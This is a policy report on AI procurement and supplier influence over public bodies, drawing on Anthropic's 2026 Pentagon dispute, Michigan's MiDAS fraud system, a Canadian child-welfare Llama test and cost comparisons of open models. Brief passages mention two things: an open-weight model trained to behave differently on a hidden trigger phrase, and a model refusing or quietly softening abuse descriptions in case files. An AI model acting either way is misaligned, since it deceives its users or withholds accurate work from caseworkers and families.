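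Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. The government's appeal in the California case was also pending in October. For now, the Defense Department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may deal with Anthropic in their other business.

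### Who needed whom

Anthropic told the court that the ban, if it stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had since risen, but Lin attributed the rise to her injunction.

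The government needed Anthropic too. It had allowed the military a six-month transition, and it was soon asking for the company's newest model, Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April for defensive work in cybersecurity. Within weeks Amodei was discussing the model with White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it.

On 1 May the Defense Department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* quotes the department's aim of preventing "AI vendor lock". The seven include a chip maker and cloud companies, so they are not interchangeable replacements for Claude. But the department had several developers to choose from, and for ordinary office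 work it had started with Google's Gemini when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. By May, 1.3 million people had used the platform.

Competition of this kind protects a buyer from lock-in, but it also makes it hard for any one developer to prevent a use it objects to. Google pulled out of Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Anthropic's refusal caused the department delay and trouble, but the department could still look for another supplier willing to allow the two uses.

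The government alone caused the other interruption of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An office whose tools ran on either model would have had to use an older one for 19 days. The British MPs who doubted that their country could count on its allies for AI were writing later that month. The February cutoff was also a government decision, made by the President while Anthropic was offering to help with an orderly move. Even a well-drafted contract with the developer does not protect an agency against either event.

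During its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department had copies of the model that Anthropic could not switch off, staff who could test a replacement, and seven other companies ready to sign agreements. The county office has none of these, and it cannot blacklist a developer. The developer's usage policy applies to the office through the software firm's contract, and the office's only real power is to stop paying for the software that holds its case files.

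A dispute in Washington could still change the county's summaries. If the county's software firm had used Claude and also had a military customer, Hegseth's order would have made the firm choose between Claude and that customer. The firm might well have moved all its customers to another model, and the county would have had no part in the decision. The order had no legal basis, but that was not settled in court until after several law firms had suggested that military contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

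## How a supplier's choices shape public decisions

The county's software firm could probably have moved its summariser to another model without breaking its contract, which is for case-management software and may not mention summaries. Because the firm runs the program, it decides which model writes the summaries, how many of the notes the model receives and which facts come first.

### What a contract leaves open

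In the 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one company would buy another when the two could sign a contract instead. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, explains that earlier theory assumed that contracts cover everything that could happen, but real contracts are vague and omit important things. Grossman and Hart concluded that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. Economists call this the residual control right.

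Hart's example is a power company that builds its plant beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The contract requires pure coal but cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within his rights to supply it. The power company then has to pay extra for better coal. If it had bought the mine at the start, it could have told the mine to supply low-ash coal.

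Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied the idea to public services, with prisons as their main example. In their model, whoever runs a service can put effort into two things that no contract can specify. Effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i spent on improvement adds quality worth β(i) after its cost. With effort counted in dollars, the public and the provider together do best if the provider stops cutting costs at the point where

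c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′(e) is what one more dollar of effort saves, and b′(e) is the quality it destroys. A private contractor can make the cut without permission and does not bear the loss of quality, so it carries on until

c′(e) = 1

Suppose the county's supplier could spend another dollar on cutting its costs, perhaps by sending the model only the newest notes. This would save the supplier $1.20 but make the summaries worth 50 cents less to the county. The supplier would gain 20 cents and go ahead, although the two sides together would lose 30 cents.

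Improvements are different, because the contractor has to negotiate with the government to be paid for them. In the model, the two sides split the gain equally, so a contractor invests only while a dollar of effort adds at least two dollars of quality. A public employee needs permission to cut costs or make improvements, and receives at most half the gain from either, or less if someone else could carry out the idea. The employee therefore has less reason than a contractor to do them. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out is generally cheaper, that quality may end up higher or lower, and that the argument for keeping a service in-house is strongest where hidden cuts do the most damage.

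The model assumes that the official wants only what is good for the public, and that the two sides cannot easily replace each other once they have begun working together. Competition between contractors would usually strengthen the case for contracting out. The model fits a summariser fairly well, because the quality of a summary is hard to specify in advance. A county that counted omissions could limit them in the contract, which would specify part of that quality.

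### Buying as a way of making policy

Some of the choices that a contract leaves open also determine how an agency treats people. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency can make policy this way without noticing. Whoever designs a decision system has to choose what it predicts, what data it learns from and which kinds of mistake are more acceptable. When a US agency makes such a choice by issuing a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. But the law on rulemaking exempts contracts, and usually only a disappointed bidder can challenge a purchase. The same choice can therefore take effect as a product setting without public comment.

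Mulligan and Bamberger's main case is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. A defendant named Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of it in sentencing. Wisconsin forbids judges to use gender as a sentencing factor, yet no court that heard the case could establish how the program used gender. The state explained that the program compares each offender with a group of the same gender. A woman and a man with identical raw scores could therefore receive different ratings, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin let Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, decide whether to compare offenders this way.

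They infer this because they found no sign, in the court record or elsewhere, that officials discussed the matter. Officials may have discussed it without writing it down. Wider support comes from a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm along with details of how it was developed, and most agencies had no record of what problem their program was meant to solve. This is good evidence that agencies knew little about their tools, but weaker evidence that sellers used the resulting freedom to set policy.

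Mulligan and Bamberger would require open deliberation when a design choice limits an agency's later discretion or favours one value over another. The size of the county's typeface would not qualify. An instruction to put safety concerns first might, since a judge who reads about a bruise before a year of good school reports may form a different view of the mother. Caseworkers have always chosen what to put first without public consultation, but the county's eighty caseworkers choose differently, and some of their choices offset others. The supplier's instruction applies to every file.

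Full rulemaking for each setting would take far too long, and Mulligan and Bamberger propose several lighter arrangements. One is "contestable design", in which a program shows its users the value judgements built into it and lets them object. Another is a central team of government technologists, modelled partly on the now dissolved 18F, that would advise agencies. AUTO-WELF recommends that citizens' councils review major technology purchases in Europe. A council could ask the county's supplier for the hidden instruction, which is short and in plain English, so members could understand it without knowing anything about parameters.

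### Defaults and thresholds in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) is the best-known American case of a program deciding welfare claims wrongly. It went live at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013 and cost $52 million. It followed logic trees (chains of fixed if-then rules) and, unlike a language model, did not learn from data.

The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible by itself. When something looked wrong, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The rules treated claimants as guilty of fraud if they did not return it or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Large penalties followed automatically. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system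 wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and that its error rate reached 93 per cent. The state took people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes.

The state auditor found a similar error rate among appealed cases, with 92 per cent of fraud findings overturned, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone would be a poor measure of all the decisions, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that many of the accused had not received proper notice, so some innocent people never appealed.

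The rule about unanswered questionnaires is the kind of default that Mulligan and Bamberger worry about. It gave silence a fixed meaning, though a claimant might not have replied because the letter went to an old address. Two contractors helped put the rule into software. FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the program, and CSG Government Solutions managed the project. Claimants sued both firms, and Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan examined the firms' roles in his 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*.

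| Choice | Who made it, on the evidence in court |
|---|---|
| Treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud | The agency, before it began working with FAST |
| Set the rules that the program and human adjudicators applied | The agency, according to testimony that CSG cited |
| Design the templates for questionnaires and notices | FAST, under its contract |
| Word the questionnaires and notices | Disputed: one state manager said FAST's staff helped, and two other officials said no contractor did |
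| Manage the project | CSG, under a state manager |

Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, said he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's 2021 ruling (*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The agency's director ordered the automatic decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Labor Department told her that an automated system may not decide that a claimant committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally found a violation in November.

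MiDAS is good evidence that a default can decide thousands of cases, but it tells us little about whether suppliers choose the defaults, because the state already had the harmful rule. The software let the state apply that rule to everyone without a human check, and the state later admitted that the check was missing.

The claimants' most useful victory was Lawson's finding that the contractors had acted as part of the state. They needed it because the US Constitution mostly restrains governments. Lawson based the finding on the fact that the contractors' employees worked beside state staff, reported to a state manager and used state email addresses. Depending on public contracts for income would not have been enough. A firm that rents out a summariser over the internet has none of these working ties, so a mother harmed by a summary would find it much harder to bring a constitutional claim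 against the supplier.

Two of the agency's supervisors did better than the firms, winning in a federal appeals court in June 2023. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote that the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law. In a separate suit in the state courts, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that victims could claim damages, and that October the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement averages about 6,700 dollars for each of its roughly 3,000 members, before lawyers' fees and on top of earlier refunds. The state's payment did not depend on whether any contractor had been at fault.

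### Usage policies and refusals

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the supplier's usage policy limited what the department could do with a model, though the department could turn to other suppliers. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) draw a broader conclusion from the dispute. (An API connects one program to another, here an agency's software to a developer's model.) They argue that as AI systems take over more decisions, policy will depend more on how officials configure and deploy those systems, which is mostly settled in procurement, and less on lawmaking and public rulemaking. They also expect career civil servants, who run the rulemaking process and can report unlawful conduct, to lose influence.

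The dispute between Anthropic and the department is the paper's only detailed case, and it doesn't fit the argument perfectly. The paper argues that Anthropic's resolve, not the law, stopped the department from using Claude in autonomous weapons. But the department could have asked another developer, and it had its own directive on such weapons. The paper also notes that political officials can easily dominate procurement, so the dispute shows a Cabinet secretary's power as much as a company's. The paper's evidence of dependence is stronger. Microsoft and Amazon also offer Claude through their own products, and nobody can reliably identify code written with its help, so an agency could not be certain it had removed every trace of Claude.

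They want Congress to ban contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to require the department to certify that it does not use AI for these purposes. They cite as precedent a 2019 defence law that restricts purchases from certain Chinese companies. In the longer term, they want the government to build its own models for the most sensitive work.

In a welfare office, the more likely problem is an accidental refusal. Claude once declined some of the US public health agency's prompts, and child protection files contain descriptions of violence and sexual abuse that a developer's filters may be designed to block. A caseworker would notice if the model refused such a file, but she might not notice if it wrote a page that softened the worst passages. This risk is plausible but has not been documented.

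### Updates and withdrawals

Mulligan and Bamberger point out that a system that keeps learning also keeps making policy long after an agency buys it. The model behind the county's summariser changes more abruptly, when the developer or the supplier replaces it. Suppose the notes give a parent's reason for missing a visit in 500 files a year. If the old model included that reason in 90 per cent of the summaries and the new one included it in 80 per cent, fifty more summaries a year would omit it, although nobody in the county had changed a rule. The new model might still be better on average, and the supplier might honestly announce it as an improvement.

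A government caused the best-documented recent interruption, when American export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Indian public bodies, banks and telecoms companies were among those with reason to worry, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). Business Today (2026) connected the episode with India's support for 12 domestic AI projects. But PIB, the Indian government's press office, had already reported in February that 12 startups had been chosen for state support, so the episode may mainly have provided a new argument for an existing programme. Neither news report describes a public decision that changed because a model was missing.

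### Demonstrations and pilots

After a sales demonstration, an agency may describe its problem to fit the product it was shown. The county could have reduced caseloads or given new caseworkers two days, instead of an afternoon, to read a file. But after managers saw a tool that writes summaries, they described the problem as a lack of summaries.

Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that this happens on a national scale. He thinks the state should identify a problem through consultation and study the possible answers before defining a supplier's task. But few companies are big enough to qualify for large data projects, and those companies end up defining the goals. His main example is digital identity. Governments could verify who people are without collecting much data about them, but over two decades many bought systems that make surveillance easier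 and exclude some people. He blames a small group of companies that share a vision of what such systems are for.

Sinha infers the suppliers' influence from the result. He does not cite a meeting, document or draft in which a supplier changed a government's aim, and governments that wanted surveillance anyway would have bought the same systems. He also partly blames officials who rely on suppliers' expertise instead of assessing the problem themselves. His wider subject is the European Commission, which has committed 1.3 billion euros to AI and other digital technology for 2025 to 2027. The Commission set that agenda itself, although he thinks companies find it easy to exploit Europe's fear of falling behind.

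Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that the one-dollar offers to US agencies entrench OpenAI and Anthropic and shut out smaller companies that cannot afford to match them. The campaign group infers this from the prices and from the history of IBM, Oracle and Microsoft in government. The US health department's notice about buying Claude without competition is better evidence, because the department defined its need by the product it had tried.

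### Partnership agreements

Some governments sign general agreements with developers before any department has chosen a product. In 2025 Britain made agreements with OpenAI and Google, and its technology department signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Google was to provide free technology and train civil servants, while OpenAI was to explore uses in justice, defence and security, according to Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025). Officials told Privacy International that they regard such arrangements as "collaborations" rather than "procurement", because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf.

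A tender gives rivals a chance to compete and produces a published statement of what the buyer needs. A collaboration may do neither, and the developer's staff help decide where the technology could be useful. People who look for uses for a particular company's product will probably find some. The department may later hold an open competition, but the developer will have had a year's head start in learning what the department wants.

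Privacy International documents the agreements and infers the risk from them. It describes its article as more a call to action than a list of bad practices, and it does not show that any of Britain's partners changed a policy. Britain has also kept more in-house skill than the agreements might suggest. A government team built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations. Consult runs on one of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI determines how the model interprets a response, although officials decide what the tool is for.

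India is a larger example of the same mixture. Its AI summit in February 2026 was part of a series that began as a forum on safety but had become a place for governments to make deals with mostly American companies, according to Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026). OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group and says its models will run on computers in India and meet the security and data rules for government work.

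Roy and Kushe (2026), in *India's AI Ecosystem*, published by Tech Policy Press, report that companies promised more than 200 billion dollars in investment at a summit, but that the government has since moved to restrict where its data is kept. In March the IT ministry issued a memorandum that in effect directs central and state governments to keep all non-classified data on government-owned or sovereign cloud systems. Approved private providers may store only applications and data that the public could obtain under India's freedom-of-information law. Depending on what counts as sovereign, the memorandum could exclude foreign companies from much of the work they hoped to win.

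Meanwhile the public alternative is short of money. After two years, the government had released less than 4 per cent of the five-year, 103-billion-rupee budget for its own AI programme. Roy and Kushe blame slow execution and effort spread too thinly, and they favour more openness to private cloud companies. They give no evidence of a supplier steering a decision. A state that courts foreign investors while underfunding its own models may still end up dependent on those investors, but the government would be at least as responsible as they would.

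In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 83 per cent of people were very or somewhat concerned about public bodies sharing data with private companies, and 3 per cent were not concerned at all. People also worried more about an AI tool, such as one that assesses eligibility for welfare, when a company had produced it. The survey isn't evidence about what suppliers do, but it does measure trust, which matters for a welfare office because its clients have to tell it private things.

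### Firms that help to write the requirements

An agency without its own experts may pay a firm to plan a purchase. In Michigan, CSG's project office supported the state and its software vendor, FAST, and its contract made it responsible for "mentoring" state employees. A state manager explained that so much administration was "not something that we did everyday". The testimony described CSG's role as procedural. The court record shows that CSG worked closely with the agency, but not that it chose what the agency should want. Michigan later hired Deloitte, a consultancy that also builds systems, to design and install the replacement for MiDAS.

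The conflict of roles is plainer in a tool that India is buying. The National e-Governance Division, the part of the IT ministry that helps departments go digital, wants an AI program to draft requests for proposals, and hopes to cut the time spent preparing documents by up to 80 per cent. The Free Press Journal reports that the five shortlisted companies already belong to a panel of companies that may bid for the government's AI projects. The winner would build and maintain software that could draft tenders for which it or its competitors will bid.

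A dishonest supplier could subtly shut out newcomers with a standard paragraph that asks every bidder for five years of government AI work, and a busy official might leave it in. The program could also help officials by reminding them to ask for error rates, which they often forget to do. Nobody has documented either effect. The division could reduce the risk by publishing the standard paragraphs.

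According to SightsIn Plus' *TCS and 5 Firms Selected to Power Government Digital Services* (2026), more than 80 companies competed for places on the panel, and the six winners did not include the large consultancies Deloitte, PwC or EY.

### How governments steer suppliers

Governments also influence suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Contracts had to include this requirement, and a supplier that broke it could have to pay for removing its product. In December the White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order. GSA's contract clause, which includes a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", is part of the same effort.

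The order shows that a customer with much more power than a county has tried to shape what models say, but it is harder to establish whether any model has changed as a result. An outsider would have to put the same questions to versions from before and after the order, then separate the order's effect from the developer's other changes. Neutrality is also difficult to define in casework. A summary that calls a mother "non-compliant" and one that says she "was unable to attend" would both pass a test for political slogans.

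If a developer adjusted its general model to satisfy Washington, the change could affect the county's summaries, and perhaps a British council's too, because many customers share the same model. The supplier would then be passing on one government's preference to agencies serving people who might have no vote in that government's elections.

Governments often fail to use the power they have as buyers. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes procurement as a neglected means of regulating AI. Until December 2018, US federal rules generally required agencies to choose the lowest qualifying bid, even for information technology. Under that rule, a seller with a cheap, carelessly made product could win a contract without any special influence.

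### Budgets and what officials wanted

Michigan's officials wanted to catch fraud well before MiDAS existed. The recession had pushed unemployment above 15 per cent, and in 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion dollars. The state auditor estimated that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost 260 million dollars, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The agency had also failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Given these problems, it would probably have looked for an automated system whichever companies were selling one.

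Redden, Dencik and Warne studied English child welfare systems in Bristol, which built its own, and Hackney, which hired a company. Both councils faced budget cuts, and both set out to find the families whom central government paid them to identify. If suppliers had been the main cause of the councils' choices, Bristol's approach should have looked very different. Two councils are too few to settle the matter, and Hackney's company may have affected details that the researchers could not see. But the payment rule, which no supplier wrote, explains why both councils looked for such families.

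## Running open models and keeping expertise in-house

Bristol could change its risk models whenever it liked because it had built them. No council can build a competitive language model, but an agency can get some of the same control by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Moon and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 at the Canadian child welfare agency and published enough detail to show how useful that control is.

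### Testing Llama on six thousand case notes

The agency, a non-profit that serves a large metropolitan area, suspected that it stayed involved with some families for longer than necessary. In the first month or so of a case, the caseworker and the family draw up a Service Plan. It lists objectives, such as a home where the parents settle conflicts peacefully, and activities meant to achieve them, such as a father learning to control his anger. The caseworker then records every visit, call and email in a case note. A program that could identify the notes showing work on the plan might help managers find stalled cases.

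Moon and colleagues sorted 720 closed cases by length into four groups of about 180 and drew 25 at random from each. They used the smallest version of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, takes up 4.9 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary computer, so no note had to leave their machines. The model received a note and an activity from the plan, summarised the note, and answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on the activity. The first author read all 6,031 notes and answered the same questions, consulting two co-authors at the agency about the unclear ones.

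The table compares the model's answers with the human reader's. False alarms are notes that only the model linked to the plan, as a share of all notes the human reader considered unrelated. Misses are notes that only she linked to the plan, as a share of all notes she linked to it.

| Length of case | Same answer | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (5 to 145 days) | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
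| Medium (146 to 232 days) | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| Long (233 to 387 days) | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| Extreme (388 to 840 days) | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The first column flatters the model, because two readers who each say yes about half the time will agree on about half the notes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of notes on which the model and the reader agreed, and c is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said yes. For short cases p is 0.804 and c is about 0.505, so agreement exceeded chance by 0.299 out of a possible 0.495, which is a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It fell to 0.40 for long cases and recovered slightly for the longest ones, but the model did worse on both of those groups than on the two shorter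 ones.

Longer notes do not explain the drop, since the notes averaged 230 to 280 words in every group. The families' situations had become more complicated: in the longer cases, more children lived away from home, courts and outside services were involved, and new problems arose that the plan did not mention. The model tended to count notes about these problems as progress on the plan. The error rates imply that the reader linked about 45 per cent of the notes in the longest cases to the plan, while the model linked about 60 per cent. A manager looking for stalled cases would have seen more work on the plan than there was, in the very cases that worried the agency.

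Moon and colleagues traced many of the errors to particular causes. When an activity mentioned a "safety plan", which has a specific meaning in child welfare, the model counted any remark about safety as a match. Because the researchers had removed names, the model could not identify which parent a note was about, although a human reader usually could. It also missed a note about a mother in psychiatric care, because the note gave only the hospital's initials and the number of a legal form.

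Other disagreements had no right answer. One plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on custody, but the caseworker ended up mediating herself, unwillingly and outside her duties. The co-authors from the agency thought frontline workers might count that as work on the plan, while managers might not. Nobody measured how often two caseworkers would agree, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the model. A larger or newer model would probably have made fewer of the other errors. The researchers tried several local models but ran the final analysis on one.

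The agency learned about this weakness because its partners could test the model freely. An agency that buys a tool can also run old files through it and count the mistakes, as the county office might with its fifty files. But Moon and colleagues had written the instruction themselves, so they could see that its wording caused some of the errors. The test also exposed a disagreement inside the agency about what progress means, which a supplier might have settled without telling anyone. However, the work required university researchers, and one person had to read six thousand notes.

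### What running the model yourself changes

If the county ran an open-weight model on its own machine, the notes would stay in the office and the model would change only when the county replaced it. American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but a downloaded model would have kept running. The county would also write its own instruction for the model and could show it to a judge or a parent's lawyer.

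A model that never changes also goes out of date. Benefit amounts and eligibility rules change every year, and without another source, the model would use the rules in its training text. An office using it to answer benefits questions would have to supply the policy manual through retrieval and keep the manual up to date.

A downloaded model also still reflects its developer's choices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. The county could therefore test how Llama describes fathers but could not find out what its training data contained about them. Publicly funded models such as Apertus are more open. Downloaded models also come with licences. Meta lets organisations use Llama 3.1 commercially if they avoid a list of prohibited uses. These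 prohibitions should not affect a welfare office, and Meta cannot see what happens on the office's machine, but the county's lawyers would still have to read the terms.

A middle course is to rent a private copy of a commercial model, as Lu and colleagues describe. The copy can run in a government-approved cloud, but the agency pays for it even when no one is using it, so this option suits heavy users.

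### What it would cost the county

Suppose the county wants its own summariser instead of the supplier's, and its eighty caseworkers each summarise two files a week, or 8,000 a year in total. A file with 300 entries, at the Canadian average of 250 words each, has 75,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. The model would read 800 million tokens a year and write perhaps 6 million.

State and local governments can get the 40 per cent discount on Claude's tokens through *Buy SI*, GSA's federal price list. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Assuming a list price of 5 dollars per million tokens read and 25 dollars per million written, the county would pay about 2,500 dollars a year for Claude.

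To run an open model, the county could rent a chip for about two dollars an hour, the rate used to calculate the training costs of DeepSeek and Olmo. One chip can run a model as small as the one Moon and colleagues used. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters and might need sixteen chips. The county would also need part of an engineer's time. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) puts the full cost of an engineer in the British government's AI team at 163,000 to 178,000 pounds a year, including pension and overheads. At 1.30 dollars to the pound, a quarter of an engineer's time would cost about 55,000 dollars a year.

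| Yearly cost in dollars | Computing | Engineer | Total | Per caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, paid by the token | 2,500 | none | 2,500 | 31 |
| Small open model, one rented chip | 17,500 | 55,000 (a quarter) | 72,500 | 906 |
| Large open model, sixteen rented chips | 280,000 | 110,000 (a half) | 390,000 | 4,875 |

The table leaves out the cost of connecting the tool to the case records and checking its summaries, which would be about the same in every row. It somewhat overstates the cost of computing, since the county could switch the chips off at night. Rented chips are in a cloud company's data centre, so a county that wants its notes to stay in the building would have to buy a machine.

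The chip is expensive for the county because it would be idle nearly all the time. Spread over a year, 800 million tokens is about 25 a second, a small fraction of what this kind of hardware can process. A developer keeps its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers. Even if Anthropic raised its prices tenfold, the county's bill would be 25,000 dollars, less than half the cost of a quarter of an engineer's time. The county would be paying about 70,000 dollars a year for control, which might be enough to employ another caseworker.

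### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was ahead of both. The method cannot count stronger models that developers may have but have not released.

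Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the tests with secret questions probably better predict how a model will do on a county's files.

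None of these indexes includes case summaries or benefits questions. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, argues that closed models are ahead mainly on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and that either kind is good enough for shorter ones. A case summary takes an experienced worker less than a day. Nathan Lambert also expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026), and summarising files fits that description. An office satisfied with the best closed model in June 2026 would have little reason to reject an equally capable open one in December.

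For the county, the more important gap is between the best open models and those it can afford to run. Kimi and Ergo are up to six months behind, but the model that confused safety plans with safety came out in 2024 and has 8 billion parameters. Small models have improved since then, but Raschka's comparison covers only the leaders. To see how a small open model now compares with a commercial one, the county could run both on the same fifty old files, if it were allowed to send those files to a developer.

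### Chinese models

The best open-weight model may be unavailable to the county for political reasons. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and a few days later Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products. GSA's contract clause relaxes its foreign-control rules only for fully open models, so the exception doesn't cover Chinese models whose training data is secret.

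Much of the worry about DeepSeek's app concerned personal data going to servers in China. A downloaded model running on the county's own computers sends no data there unless someone connects it to a service that does. Its developer could still have trained it to behave differently when a particular phrase appears in the input, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the parameters. The model may also reflect the Chinese government's views on sensitive subjects, which would matter more for a foreign ministry than for a county writing foster-care summaries.

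For a welfare office, the legal risk is probably greater than either. If the state extended a ban from the app to the model, the county would have to replace its summariser at short notice, with all the costs of changing supplier. Avoiding Chinese models means being about three months behind, the difference between Kimi and Ergo on Raschka's measure, which matters little for a tool that writes summaries.

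### Britain's in-house team

The British government's Incubator for AI builds AI tools for the rest of the public sector. It has about sixty people, most of them hired from outside the civil service. Wani, who helped to write a guide based on the team's experience, has estimated the cost of an engineer. On that estimate, a team of sixty engineers would cost about 10 million pounds a year, less than 2 per cent of the 573 million that British public bodies had spent on AI contracts by August 2025. Wani calculates that a consultant from a large firm would cost 198,000 to 308,000 pounds for a year's work. Consultants also take what they have learned with them when the project ends.

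The Incubator for AI's best-known product was Redbox, a chat tool for civil servants. The team rolled it out to more than 6,000 users, then closed it because Copilot and Gemini had become widely available in government. Redbox also relied on a private developer's model. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, a page by staff who worked on the tool, names Claude as the model, but the official record published by DSIT, the technology department, lists no external supplier. A minister who read only the official record could have concluded that the tool was entirely the government's own.

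When the central team stopped work on Redbox in December 2025, the Department for Business and Trade renamed its own version and carried on. The government had published Redbox's code, and *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department had spent two years adapting the code to its own users, including people who handle sensitive material. The department could continue because it had the code and engineers who understood it.

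The Incubator's other tools do jobs that office software does not. Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to sort responses to public consultations, has handled 38 consultations in ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, according to Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. That page puts the time saved at tens of thousands of hours, while Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* puts it at 200,000, so at least one of the figures needs explaining.

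Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) calls the team's projects relatively small in scale compared with the 45 billion pounds a year that the technology department hopes to save with AI. The government's own review of its wider set of AI pilots, Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), reports that departments repeatedly did similar work in parallel, and that purchasing rules and data that were not ready slowed the move beyond pilots.

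The team also has ties to the companies whose models it uses. *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (Horton, 2025) reports that Meta gave a million dollars for a fellowship that places AI experts in the Incubator for AI for a year. The Incubator advertises that former staff now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This suggests that the government has to keep rebuilding its expertise, since the developers hire from the same small pool. None of these ties is evidence that a developer has steered the team's choices.

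### The American shared platform

USAi is GSA's gateway to several developers' models. It consists of a chat tool, a connection for agencies' own software and a console for tracking usage. GSA does not train any of the models. When it suspended Anthropic's models on 27 February 2026, every agency on the platform lost access to them at once, though staff could switch to another developer's model on the same screen.

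Congress paid for USAi's free first year with appropriations to the Federal Citizen Services Fund. GSA told Nextgov that charging agencies would let it invest in security and meet growing demand without depending only on appropriations (*GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi*, 2026). The GSA division behind USAi also runs services that must by law recover their full costs, and it has struggled to meet that requirement.

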